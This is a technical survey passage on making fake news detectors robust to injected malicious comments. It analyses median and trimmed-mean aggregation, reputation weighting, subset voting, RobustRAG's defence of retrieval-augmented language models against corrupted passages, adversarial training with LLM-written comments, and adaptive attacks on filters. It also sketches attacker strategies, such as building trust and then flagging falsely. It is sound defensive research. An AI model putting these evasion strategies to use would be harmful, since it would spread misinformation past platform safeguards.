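Suppose a fake article has nine genuine comments, all scoring 0.8. If scores had no lower limit, one injected comment scoring −3 would pull the mean down to 0.42 and change the verdict to "real". The trimmed mean would drop that comment, and the median would stay at 0.8. Keeping every score between 0 and 1 is a useful defence in itself, because an injected comment can then score no lower than 0.

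| Injected comments scoring 0 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The mean gives the wrong verdict at six injected comments (an attack ratio of 67%), the trimmed mean at seven (78%) and the median at nine (100%).

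Real discussions would be easier to attack, because people rarely agree so completely. If five genuine comments scored 0.8 and four scored 0.2, two injected comments with low scores would bring the median down to 0.2. The median's breakdown point of one half guarantees only that a minority of injected comments can't push the median outside the range of the genuine scores. When those scores lie on both sides of the cut-off, a few injected comments can still change the verdict.

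The median's resistance to extreme scores can also make the detector miss fake articles when nobody is attacking. Suppose seven of the nine genuine comments on a fake article are jokes and small talk scoring 0.4, and two come from well-informed readers and score 1.0. The mean is 0.53, so the detector labels the article fake. With the median, 0.4, it misses the fake. It also misses it with the trimmed mean, 0.49, which drops one of the two informed comments.

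This second example may be closer to a typical comment section than the first. Only 15.1% of comments in Zhang and colleagues' data were reasoned challenges to the post, so the median comment would usually not be one. If these comments got the highest scores, a 20% trimmed mean would discard them all.

Most comment-aware detectors also combine vectors rather than single scores, and there is no obvious way to take the median of several vectors. A developer could take the median of each coordinate, but the result may not resemble any of the comments. For instance, doing this for (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives (0, 0, 0). A simpler approach is to run the detector on the article with one comment at a time and take the median of the resulting probabilities, but the detector then can't use anything that depends on reading several comments together, such as a question and its answer.

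### Weighting people by their record

A detector could give well-informed readers more influence if it knew who they were. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents Detective, an algorithm that learns from experience which users those are. It doesn't read comments, but uses the flags users raise when they report an article as fake. Facebook had recently introduced a flagging tool in Germany.

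In each round, Detective estimates how likely each article is to be fake and how many more people would see it, then sends a few articles to an expert. If the expert confirms that an article is fake, the platform blocks it. The expert's answers also show which users flagged correctly.

For each user, Detective estimates the probability *h* that they flag a fake article and the probability *e* that they flag a real one. A flag multiplies the odds that the article is fake by *h*/*e*. If the user saw the article and didn't flag it, Detective multiplies the odds by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *e*). The table shows how one flag from each of the three kinds of user in the paper's simulation affects an article that starts with a 20% probability of being fake.

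| User | Flags fake articles | Flags real articles | Effect on the odds | Probability after one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% | × 9 | 69% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | none | 20% |
| Spammer | 10% | 90% | ÷ 9 | 3% |

A known spammer is as informative as a good user because Detective can reverse the spammer's judgement. Detective can therefore cope with a majority of hostile users, which would make a median fail.

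Detective has to learn these probabilities while it is stopping fake news. If it always relied on its best current estimate of each user, it might never learn whether someone with a short record is reliable. Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrate this with two users, one known to be slightly better than chance and another who is either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that uses only best estimates can keep following the first user forever. Detective instead draws each user's probabilities at random from the range that fits their record, so it sometimes treats the second user as excellent and learns from the result.

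Tschiatschek and colleagues tested Detective on a real Facebook network of 4,039 users, but simulated the articles, their spread and the flags. Twenty-five new articles appeared in each of 100 rounds, and an expert reviewed five articles per round. Detective performed almost as well as a program that knew all the true labels. In a separate test with only good users and spammers, a version that trusted everyone equally got worse as the share of spammers rose, while Detective remained effective even when most users were spammers. The paper gives these results only in charts, without exact values.

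The set-up favoured Detective in some respects. About 20% of the articles were fake, or five per round, so there were enough expert reviews for nearly every fake article. In the default setting, users judged every article they saw. A separate test with less active users found that Detective still used their flags effectively. On a real platform, most people would flag so rarely that Detective would have little record of their accuracy to learn from. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a LinkedIn study by Freeman, which found that few users were skilled at spotting fake accounts and stayed accurate over time.

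A more serious limitation is that the simulated users never changed their behaviour. A real attacker could flag accurately for months to earn trust and then exploit it. Suppose an account has flagged all 18 fake articles that experts reviewed and none of the 18 real ones. If Detective started with uniform priors for *h* and *e*, it would estimate them at 95% and 5%. One false flag from the account would then multiply a real article's estimated odds of being fake by 19, which would raise a probability of 20% to 83%.

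Detective would adjust to the deception only slowly, because it assumes that an account's behavior doesn't change and so counts its whole history. After an expert exposed one false flag, the account's next flag would still multiply the odds by 10, and after five, by 4.

To promote fake news, the account would only need to see a fake article and not flag it. This would divide the odds by 19 and make an expert review less likely. Without a review, the account's record would stay clean. Detective's random draws might occasionally send such an article to an expert anyway, but the paper doesn't test this.

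Giving recent behaviour more weight would shorten the period in which a once-trusted account could do damage. A platform could also cap each account's influence, for instance by not letting a flag multiply or divide the odds by more than 3. The cap would also reduce the influence of trusted fact-checkers.

Even with a cap, Detective's formula treats every user's judgment as independent. Ten accounts that are each right 60% of the time would each multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would multiply them by about 58. If one person controlled all ten, the formula would count that person's opinion ten times.

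QuickStop, Wei and colleagues' program for classifying stories from retweets, shows how much influence an uncapped signal can have. It sorts retweets into four classes by the features of the two accounts involved, then compares how often one class follows another in real news and in misinformation. On Weibo, the least suspicious class was followed by the most suspicious one 1.2% of the time for real news and 42.1% of the time for misinformation. That single step multiplies the odds of misinformation by about 35, enough to raise a 20% probability to 90%. To demote a real story, an attacker might only need to have accounts that look like bots retweet it.

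Wei and colleagues call QuickStop "robust" in the sense that it tolerates errors in what it learned from its training data. Their tests of this robustness don't involve an attacker.

A detector that used Detective's method on comments would first have to decide whether each comment supports or challenges the article. It would also lack Detective's main safeguard, an expert who checks an article before the platform blocks it.

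### Voting over random subsets

Another approach needs no information about users. The detector repeatedly draws a few comments at random and classifies the article with only those comments, then takes a majority vote over the results. If few comments are injected, most draws contain none of them.

The method comes from *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021), which was designed to protect programs that recognise objects from 3D scans. A scan is an unordered collection of points, and an attacker can make a program misidentify the object by adding a few more. A comment section is similar because it is also a collection that outsiders can add to.

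The method has a guarantee that follows from counting. Suppose an article has *n* genuine comments and each subset contains *k* of them. There are C(*n*, *k*) different subsets, and *p* is the share of them for which the detector gives the right verdict.

1. An attacker injects *m* comments, so there are now C(*n* + *m*, *k*) possible subsets.
2. C(*n*, *k*) of these contain only genuine comments. The detector classifies them exactly as before, so a share *p* of them still gives the right verdict.
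3. In the worst case, every subset with at least one injected comment gives the wrong verdict.

The share of votes for the right verdict is therefore at least

p × C(n, k) / C(n + m, k).

If this is above one half, the attack can't change the majority, regardless of what the injected comments contain or how well the attacker knows the defence. For two labels, this is the same condition that Liu and colleagues derive for added points. They also prove that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about the classifier.

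Twenty genuine comments form 1,140 clean subsets of three. Injecting two comments raises the total to 1,540, so a verdict keeps at least 74% of its original vote share. Injecting eight raises the total to 3,276 and lowers that minimum to 35%, which is too little to guarantee the right verdict even if every clean subset gives it. With subsets of one, the minimum for eight injected comments is 71%.

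The last two columns of the table give the largest number of injected comments for which the guarantee holds, again with 20 genuine comments.

| Comments per subset | Factor, 2 injected | Factor, 8 injected | Guaranteed limit if *p* = 100% | Guaranteed limit if *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 19 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2 | 1 |
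| 10 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

On a busy article, the factor depends almost entirely on the attack ratio. If all the clean subsets agree, the guarantee holds up to a ratio of about 41% with subsets of two comments, 26% with subsets of three and 7% with subsets of ten. MALCOM still did well at a ratio of 40% in a white-box test, and to guarantee a verdict at that ratio, the detector would have to use subsets of one or two comments.

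Using such small subsets may not reduce accuracy much. Wang and colleagues' copy of dEFEND was 75% to 86% accurate when they trained and tested it with two comments per post. Liu and colleagues found that a classifier works much better on subsets if it has trained on subsets, so a developer should probably train the detector the same way. But we can't work out *p* for any particular article from these accuracies, and the guarantee is much weaker when the votes are close.

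A unanimous vote doesn't always show that the comments are reliable. The detector receives the same article with every subset of comments, so if it makes little use of the comments, it will give nearly the same verdict each time. The vote will be hard to change, but a convincing fake article may fool the detector on every subset.

The guarantee covers the worst possible classifier, so a real one may withstand more injected comments. In the earlier example of nine genuine comments scoring 0.8, subsets of three guarantee the right verdict against only two injected comments. If the detector averages the scores within each subset, it gives the right verdict with up to eight, because most subsets still contain at least two genuine comments.

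Subset voting doesn't solve the problem of a well-informed minority, though. In the example with two informed comments and seven that score 0.4, 58% of the subsets of three contain at least one informed comment, and their averages are high enough to label the article fake. The majority vote is therefore correct, but injecting one comment that scores 0 reduces the share of subsets that label the article fake to 42% and reverses the result. With subsets of one, only 22% of the votes would be correct even without an attack.

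### What a guarantee means in practice

A platform sees a discussion only after any attack has happened, so it can't measure *p* on the genuine comments alone. It can still ask whether removing the injected comments would change the verdict. Suppose an article has 28 comments and the platform believes that at most eight are injected. If exactly eight are, 35% of all subsets of three are clean. Removing the eight comments could change the verdict only if at least half of these clean subsets, or 17% of all subsets, disagreed with the overall vote. If more than 83% of all subsets agree with it, fewer than 17% disagree, so the verdict wouldn't change. If at most two of 22 comments are injected, agreement above 63% is enough.

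This calculation depends on the platform's estimate of how many comments are injected. If the true number is ten, a guarantee against eight doesn't apply. The guarantee also covers only whether injected comments changed the verdict. A detector can reach the wrong verdict from genuine comments, and the vote will protect that verdict from injected comments too.

The computation is manageable because the detector can encode each comment once and repeat only the steps that combine the vectors. A discussion with 28 comments has 3,276 subsets of three, few enough to try them all. For larger collections, Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets and used a statistical margin to allow for chance.

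Their results on 3D scans are impressive, but the attacks changed only a small share of each scan. When an attacker could change any 30 points in each scan, PointGuard guaranteed a correct answer on 69.7% of the test scans, while an unprotected classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Each scan had 2,048 points, so the attacker controlled only 1.5% of them. By comparison, 1.5% of 20 comments is less than one comment.

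### Voting over separate groups

Random subsets overlap, so one injected comment can appear in many of them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses groups that don't overlap. Its defence, RobustRAG, protects language models that answer questions using passages found by a search. The model answers the question separately for each group of passages, and RobustRAG then combines the answers. A malicious passage can affect only the answer from its own group.

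Xiang and colleagues explain the guarantee with a simple majority vote in which each passage forms its own group. If the leading answer is ahead by more votes than the attacker has passages, the attacker can't overturn it. Under the same rule, nine genuine comments that all point to "fake" would resist eight injected comments, as they would with the median.

Larger groups give the model more context for each answer, but leave fewer groups to outvote the corrupted ones. RobustRAG groups neighbouring passages. If a detector grouped neighbouring comments in the same way, one comment inserted near the top could change the makeup of every later group. The detector could avoid this by assigning each comment to a fixed group based on its text or identification number.

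RobustRAG also partly solves the problem with medians. The model can answer "I don't know" when a group contains nothing useful, and the program ignores that answer. If a detector similarly ignored the seven uninformative comments in the earlier example, the two informed ones would win by two votes to none. But an attacker could then force a tie by injecting two comments.

Xiang and colleagues make a similar point about their own problem, where a reliable answer is possible only if useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. By the same reasoning, if three of 20 genuine comments contain evidence, only those three count against the malicious ones. A comment-aware detector is in a slightly better position because it can also rely on the article's text, though that text may be misleading.

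In tests with questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. RobustRAG's guarantee held for 38% of the questions, while the ordinary system had no guarantee. RobustRAG also cut the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90% to around 10%. The tests used older language models, including Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5.

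In most of the tests, only one of the ten passages was malicious. Xiang and colleagues consider this realistic because a search engine chooses the passages, and an attacker can't easily control most of the top results. Comment sections usually have no comparable selection step.

No published study appears to have applied PointGuard's or RobustRAG's method to comments on news articles. The counting arguments apply to comments too, because they don't depend on what the items are. A new experiment would be needed to measure how much accuracy a comment-aware detector would lose and how often its votes would be decisive enough for a guarantee.

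### Learned attention and noise gates

Some detectors already learn to give certain comments less weight. dEFEND does so with co-attention, but this didn't protect it from the misleading comments that Tong and colleagues generated.

Learned weights have no useful breakdown point unless the developer adds a limit. In the example with nine genuine comments scoring 0.8, one injected comment scoring 0 changes the verdict if it receives more than 37.5% of the total weight. A typical attention formula allows this, so an attacker can look for comments that support the wrong label and receive a large weight.

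Newer detectors use stronger gates to remove noise. *Noise-Filtering Enhanced Graph Transformer for Robust Fake News Detection* (2026) describes NEGT, which represents an article's spread as a graph of users and their interactions. NEGT aims to remove interactions irrelevant to the task by applying the information bottleneck to its attention weights. This training principle makes a model discard as much of its input as it can while still predicting the right label. *Propagation Structure-Aware Graph Transformer for Robust and Interpretable Fake News Detection* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier detector that uses the same principle to remove noise from users who have little to do with the news item.

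This should help with ordinary noise. If "lol" appears equally often under real and fake articles, a model can ignore it without losing accuracy. But an attacker chooses an injected comment for its effect on the label. If the comment contains words that the detector associates with real news, the gate is likely to treat it as relevant. The gate might also remove genuine comments and leave the injected one with more influence than before.

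Both abstracts claim robustness, and NEGT's specifies "noise robustness", but neither names an attack. A test with random noise would show how well the gate handles irrelevant users, but not users trying to deceive it.

*Supporting Truths and Challenging Lies* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents comment self-selection as a way to improve fake news detection. A method that chooses better comments from an ordinary discussion may still choose comments that attackers wrote to be selected, so a platform should likewise check which attacks the method has been tested against before using it as a defence.

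There is direct evidence that graph transformers, which include NEGT, can be fragile. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on five designs, including on graphs of how PolitiFact and GossipCop articles had spread. Adding nodes to a graph could halve a model's accuracy while changing only 2% of the graph's connections. The attacker had full knowledge of the model, and the five designs did not include NEGT or its predecessor.

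Standard attacks couldn't be applied directly to these models because the outputs of some components change in jumps, leaving an attacker no gradient to follow. Foth and colleagues first had to build smooth approximations of those components. A developer who tried only standard attacks could easily have mistaken their failure for robustness. The same could happen with a noise gate that either keeps or drops each comment.

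A developer can combine a learned gate with a fixed limit, for example by allowing no comment more than twice the average weight. In the example with nine genuine comments, two injected comments could then hold at most 36% of the weight, which is too little to change the verdict, but three could hold half and change it. With an ordinary mean, which weights all comments equally, five would not change it. The limit prevents a single comment from taking over, but the gate can still give some comments extra weight. This lets it favour a good refutation, but also makes it easier to attack than an ordinary mean.

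## Does training on malicious comments make filtering unnecessary?

Adversarial training teaches the detector to classify news correctly despite malicious comments, rather than removing them. Le and colleagues suggested this as a defence against MALCOM but left testing it to future work. In later experiments, one detector trained this way regained nearly all the performance it had lost to malicious comments. But those experiments didn't compare training with filtering, and the detector may have learned little more than to ignore comments.

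### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's parameters, θ, to reduce its average loss *L*, which is large when the detector gives the true label *y* a low probability. Adversarial training adds a set of injected comments *A* to the comments *C* on each article *x*. In its strictest form, it uses the most harmful set available:

minimise over θ the average of max_A L(f(x, C ∪ A), y).

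Searching for the worst possible comments at every training step would take too long, so researchers approximate. *HAT4RD* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2021) shifts the vectors that represent posts and whole discussions in whichever direction increases the detector's loss, instead of writing new comments. This avoids the need for a text generator, but a slightly altered vector is a poor substitute for a new comment from another user.

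Song, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary-Aware Rumor Detection*, train a program to write malicious replies, in three stages:

1. The generator learns to write the next real reply in a conversation, while the detector learns to recognise rumours.
2. The detector stays fixed, and the generator learns to write replies that reverse its verdicts but still resemble human writing.
3. The generator stays fixed, and the detector trains on its replies with the correct labels.

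The generator also chooses which post to answer. In one example, the predicted probability of a rumour ranged from 30% to 70% depending on where the malicious reply appeared. The generator fooled existing detectors at least 25% of the time, and Song and colleagues report that the third stage significantly reduced its success. But an attacker could train a new generator against the hardened detector, and the three stages don't include this attack.

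### CogniDir's training loop

CogniDir is the most detailed attempt to train a detector against malicious comments. It was called AdComment in an earlier version of the paper, *Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments*, by Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025). Its detector encodes the article and each comment with BERT, a pretrained language model, then uses attention to relate the encodings to each other and classifies them together.

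Three language models first write a pool of comments that use fact distortion, logical confusion or emotional manipulation. Each training article gets six of these comments, split equally among the three types in the first round. After each round, the program tests the detector on three validation sets, one for each type, and adjusts the split for the next round.

For each type, it records the detector's accuracy *a* and average loss *m*. It converts the loss into

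q = exp(−m),

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the detector gave to the true labels. A few confident mistakes reduce *q* sharply. The vulnerability score combines the two measures:

s = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q).

Each type's share of the next round's budget is its score plus one, divided by the total for all three types:

p_j = (s_j + 1) / (s_F + s_L + s_E + 3).

The accuracies in this example are those Tong and colleagues report for the start of training, but the values of *q* are invented.

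| Type of comment | *a* | *q* | *s* | Share | Share of six comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact distortion | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 30.8% | 1.85 |
| Logical confusion | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 34.0% | 2.04 |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 35.2% | 2.11 |

The program rounds each number down and gives any remaining comments to the types with the largest fractional parts. This gives two comments of each type, the same as in the first round. Adding one to every score keeps the shares close together, and a budget of six is too small to reflect modest differences. With the other rows unchanged, emotional manipulation would get a third comment only if its *q* fell below about 0.10.

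The score *s* can also miss the type of comment that most needs training. If the detector were confidently wrong about every article with one type of comment, *a* and *q* would both be close to zero, and so would *s*. That type would then look as safe as one the detector always handled correctly. The reported accuracies stayed well above zero and rose during training. Accuracy on emotional manipulation improved most, from 0.59 to 0.82, while logical confusion went from 0.69 to 0.83 and fact distortion, already the easiest, reached 0.90.

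CogniDir adapts only the mixture of comments. It doesn't write new ones against the detector's current weaknesses, as an adaptive attacker would.

### How much performance training restored

The first table gives CogniDir's macro-F1. The attack is the same before and after robust training.

| CogniDir's comments and training | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.955 | 0.936 | 0.822 |
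| Attack, before robust training | 0.792 | 0.728 | 0.552 |
| Attack, after robust training | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.812 |

The second table gives the scores of five other detectors under attack after robust training. The figure in brackets is the share of the lost performance that training recovered. A share above 100% means the trained detector did better under attack than the ordinary one did on the original comments.

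| Detector | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.745 (10%) | 0.585 (9%) | 0.687 (116%) |
| Dual-CAN | 0.578 (40%) | 0.580 (33%) | 0.546 (67%) |
| GenFEND | 0.867 (86%) | 0.761 (48%) | 0.606 (73%) |
| L-Defense | 0.759 (30%) | 0.702 (19%) | 0.709 (137%) |
| ARG | 0.820 (76%) | 0.803 (96%) | 0.609 (62%) |

On Weibo16, CogniDir recovered 94% of what it had lost, while dEFEND rose only from 0.727 to 0.745. CogniDir's result was stable, averaging 0.943 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.011.

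These differences can't be credited to the adaptive loop alone, because CogniDir also has a different detector, which was the most accurate of the six under attack even before robust training. Tong and colleagues don't make clear whether they trained the other detectors on the same adaptive mixture. They also list scores "after robust training" for general language models that they say they did not fine-tune, without explaining what that training was.

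After training, attacks still succeeded 11.6% of the time on average, which Tong and colleagues describe as a 45% reduction. Before training, the success rate was 14.5% even with no injected comments, and the same unexplained error may account for part of the 11.6%.

### What the ablations show

Tong and colleagues also tested CogniDir with individual components removed or replaced.

| Version | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
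|---|---|---|---|
| No generated comments in training | 0.792 | 0.728 | 0.552 |
| Random vulnerability scores | 0.821 | 0.792 | 0.613 |
| Softmax instead of the allocation formula | 0.855 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| Full system | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.822 |

The first row repeats the scores under attack before robust training, so it adds no evidence. The 0.822 listed for the full system on RumourEval-19 is the same as its score on the original comments, but the main results list 0.812 after training.

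The drop of 9 to 13 points in the third row is hard to explain. A softmax gives each type a share proportional to exp(*s*) instead of *s* + 1, and the two are nearly equal for small scores. In the example above, both rules give two comments of each type. The scores in the real runs may have been much more uneven than in the example, or the versions may have differed in some other way. Tong and colleagues repeated the main experiment for CogniDir and GenFEND but report no repeated runs for the ablations, so chance could also account for some of the drop.

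### Resisting comments or ignoring them

A detector can resist malicious comments by learning which ones to rely on. It can also stop using comments, which makes it immune to injected ones but loses the evidence in genuine ones.

Training can encourage the second solution. Suppose the overall tone of the comments points to the correct label for 65% of ordinary articles, but only 5% of attacked ones. If a quarter of the training articles are attacked, the tone is right exactly half the time, and a detector that can't distinguish the two groups learns to ignore it. If half are attacked, the tone is right only 35% of the time, and the detector does better by predicting the opposite of what the tone indicates.

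The second case may be relevant to CogniDir. Its malicious comments are meant to mislead, so they should usually argue for the wrong label, and the published examples under a real article all cast doubt on it. The dataset has six comments per test article, which is also the budget for malicious ones. If all six are malicious, a detector could score well by reversing whatever the comments imply. On a real platform, that detector would treat genuine disbelief as a sign that an article was true. An attacker who discovered this could promote a fake article by posting comments that called it fake.

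The published scores aren't enough to determine whether training on malicious comments makes filtering unnecessary. They cover the ordinary detector both with original comments and under attack, but the trained detector only under attack. If the trained detector scored well below 0.955 on Weibo16 with original comments, training would have reduced its ability to use evidence from honest comments.

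Tong and colleagues gave every baseline the comments, so a second missing comparison is the same detector trained and tested on articles alone. If that detector also scored about 0.945 on Weibo16, CogniDir's training would have achieved no more under attack than deleting every comment. If it scored 0.85, the comments would be helping the trained detector, although possibly because it had learned to reverse the signals from malicious ones.

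Some of the recovery might also come from making the training and test data more alike. The early detectors tested by Wang and colleagues did best when training and testing used similar numbers of comments. In most settings, they also did better with generated comments that were not attacks than with the original comments. Training CogniDir's detector on an equal number of harmless generated comments would show how much of its recovery depends on learning to resist deception.

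### The same generators in training and testing

CogniDir's training and test comments come from the same three language models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen-32B. Tong and colleagues chose a mixture so that the detector couldn't rely on one model's vocabulary or sentence patterns. They compared the mixture with Qwen-32B alone, again for both training and testing.

| CogniDir's comments and training | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
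|---|---|---|---|
| Attack after training, Qwen only | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| Attack after training, three generators | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.812 |
| Original comments | 0.955 | 0.936 | 0.822 |

The score of 0.924 is suspicious because an attack should not make a detector better than it was with the original comments. Tong and colleagues say the score may partly reflect shortcuts specific to the generator, and they point out that CogniDir shows no such increase with the mixture. But L-Defense's score on RumourEval-19 rose by almost as much with all three generators, from 0.610 on the original comments to 0.709 after training. With only 55 test articles, chance could explain much of either result, but mixing generators doesn't seem to rule out shortcuts.

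Training on two generators and testing on the third would be a better check, and testing on comments from a newer model would be better still, but the experiments include neither. Tong and colleagues leave testing on naturally occurring attacks to future work. The human comments reused in the attack by Koren and colleagues would be a particularly useful test, because they have no generator's style for the detector to recognise.

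### Training compared with filtering

Tong and colleagues include no filters in their comparison of defences. They criticise Le and colleagues for not proposing an effective defence, but they don't run the spelling and relevance tests from Le's paper.

In *Beyond Detection* (2023), Chang, Song and colleagues argue for filtering instead, because retraining a whole detector takes time and may teach it to recognise only the attacks used in training. Their filter uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each reply and tries to reconstruct it. They train it on genuine replies, so it should reconstruct unusual ones less accurately. The filter keeps a fixed share of the replies with the smallest reconstruction errors, groups them by similarity, and passes one representative from each group to the detector.

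The attack used the same kind of generator that Song and colleagues used. The table shows accuracy when the filter kept only 5% of replies.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack, no filter | Attack with filter | Attack success rate, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RumorEval2019 | 64.6% | 33.4% | 59.6% | 62.3% → 19.2% |
| Twitter15 | 85.6% | 34.0% | 80.1% | 63.9% → 10.7% |
| Twitter16 | 84.5% | 28.1% | 77.0% | 72.2% → 13.7% |

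The filter recovered 84% to 89% of the lost accuracy without retraining the detector. That is close to CogniDir's recovery on Weibo16, but the detectors, attacks and labels differ, so the figures don't show which defence is better.

The filter's success, like that of adversarial training, raises the question of how much the detector still uses replies. Accuracy under attack improved as the filter became stricter, rising on Twitter15 from 75.0% when it kept a quarter of the replies to 80.1% when it kept a twentieth. A detector that sees so few replies must get much of its evidence from the original post. The main results don't include the filter on threads without an attack, so they don't show what the discarded replies would have contributed. The generator was also trained to fool the detector, not the filter.

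Song and colleagues combine filtering with adversarial training. Their detector represents a conversation as a network of posts and replies, and a learned filter adds a score to each link's existing weight of one. The third stage of adversarial training adjusts this filter along with the rest of the detector. If the score lies between zero and one, as it would with a standard sigmoid function, every weight stays between one and two, so no link can have less than half the weight of another. The filter could then favour some replies but couldn't remove any.

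A developer could instead put an ordinary filter in front of the detector and train the detector on injected comments that pass it. The filter would remove crude attacks and large numbers of near-copies, while training would focus on the comments most likely to reach the detector. The filter could then be less strict and keep more genuine comments. This combination still needs to be tested directly against each defence used alone.

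### Falling back on the article's text

A detector can also rely on the article when the comments look unreliable. Recent systems include parts of this design, although none was built to resist injected comments.

*Ahead of the Spread* starts with a classifier that reads only the article's text. If the classifier gives the article a probability *p* of being fake, its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Because simulation takes a lot of computation, the system simulates the news's spread only when this confidence is below a threshold. A comment-aware detector could use the same rule to decide when to read comments. With a 90% threshold, it would use only the text to judge an article that the classifier gave a 4% probability of being fake, so injected comments couldn't change the verdict. But genuine comments couldn't correct it either if the article was a convincing fake.

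*Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) describes EASE, a detector that assesses its evidence before using it. If it rates both the outside evidence and a language model's reasoning as unreliable, it uses emotional and stylistic cues in the article, such as exaggerated or provocative wording. A similar system could assess user comments before using them, but a plausible injected comment might pass. The emotional and stylistic cues are also weak against a fake article written in the style of ordinary news.

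He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FACTGUARD*, weight a language model's advice by how useful it seems. They also train a smaller detector to reproduce much of the full system's behaviour from the article alone. A detector trained on articles with genuine comments could similarly be used to train a version that reads only the article. Injected comments could not affect that version after deployment, but it would also miss anything useful that readers' comments revealed about a new story.

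How much performance a detector loses by falling back on the article alone depends on how much the comments were contributing. dEFEND's lead of about seven points over the best article-only detector roughly indicates the size of the loss. Attackers could also trigger the fallback on purpose by posting obvious spam, which could lead the detector to disregard genuine refutations. A filter that becomes stricter when it suspects an attack has the same weakness. Judging each comment separately would make this attack harder, but it would require a filter again.

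## How should a comment filter be tested?

Most of the attacks Le and colleagues ran against their spelling and relevance filter were older than the filter. TextBugger, for instance, isn't designed to get past a spelling test, so catching it shows that the filter works against attackers who don't know about it. A real attacker can see which comments disappear and write different ones, so a credible test has to include an adaptive attacker, who knows or learns how the defence works.

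### What happened to earlier defences

The best evidence on how to test a filter comes from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by making small changes to a picture. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting such pictures. They considered three attackers: one who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how its developers had trained it but had to build a copy. An attacker who targeted any one of the ten detectors could get past it.

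Three of the ten methods trained a network to recognise altered images. Two of these were very similar and caught at least 98% of the handwritten digits altered by the unaware attacker. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool these two detectors as well as the classifier, it succeeded every time with only about 10% more alteration to the images.

Another method ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged any image on which the results varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They worked out why the attack's search was going badly, changed what it was optimising, and reached a success rate of 98%. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the method withstood an adaptive attack.

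That kind of mistake was still common three years later. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks, but often reused one that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen with attacks that were simpler than the developers' own. They concluded that nobody can automate this testing, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

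Many defences combined with adversarial training have been found to be less robust than adversarial training alone. Anyone who puts a filter in front of an adversarially trained comment-aware detector should therefore compare the detector's robustness with and without the filter.

Comments differ from images in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. An image attacker has to keep the picture almost unchanged, while a commenter can write anything that passes the filter. But pixel values can be changed gradually, which makes a successful alteration easier to find than it is with words. The image results are a good reason to doubt a filter tested only on old attacks, though they don't prove that comment filters will fail. New comment attacks also keep appearing, such as the one Ahmed and Spezzano published in 2026.

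### What a test should report

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a filter, because filters with very different removal and false removal rates can be equally accurate. A test should report both rates at several thresholds, so that a platform can choose the balance it needs. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Measuring such a low rate requires many genuine comments. Even if a filter deletes none of 300 genuine comments, its actual false removal rate could be as high as 1%.

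The test should also measure the detector's accuracy with the filter on and no attack, because most articles will not be attacked. Suppose a filter lowers accuracy on unattacked articles from 80% to 78% and raises it on attacked ones from 40% to 70%. This filter improves overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of articles are attacked.

A test should report attack success separately for fake news promotion and real news demotion, because an average of the two could hide that a filter reduces one but makes the other easier. For example, a filter that deleted every comment expressing disbelief would stop some demotion attacks, but it would help promotion attacks by removing refutations.

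Results also need to include both the attack ratio and the number of genuine comments. A ratio of 40% could mean two injected comments beside five genuine ones, or 400 beside 1,000. A filter that looks for bursts might catch the 400 but miss the two. An article with no genuine comments has no attack ratio, so the test should report the number of injected comments instead.

The test should state how many comments, accounts and queries the adaptive attacker can use. If 10% of an attacker's comments pass a filter, someone who can try 20 independent ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The test should count queries to the filter and to the detector separately, because an outsider can often see whether a comment stays up but may never see the detector's verdict. The number of accounts matters most for filters that use account age, rate limits or signs of coordination.

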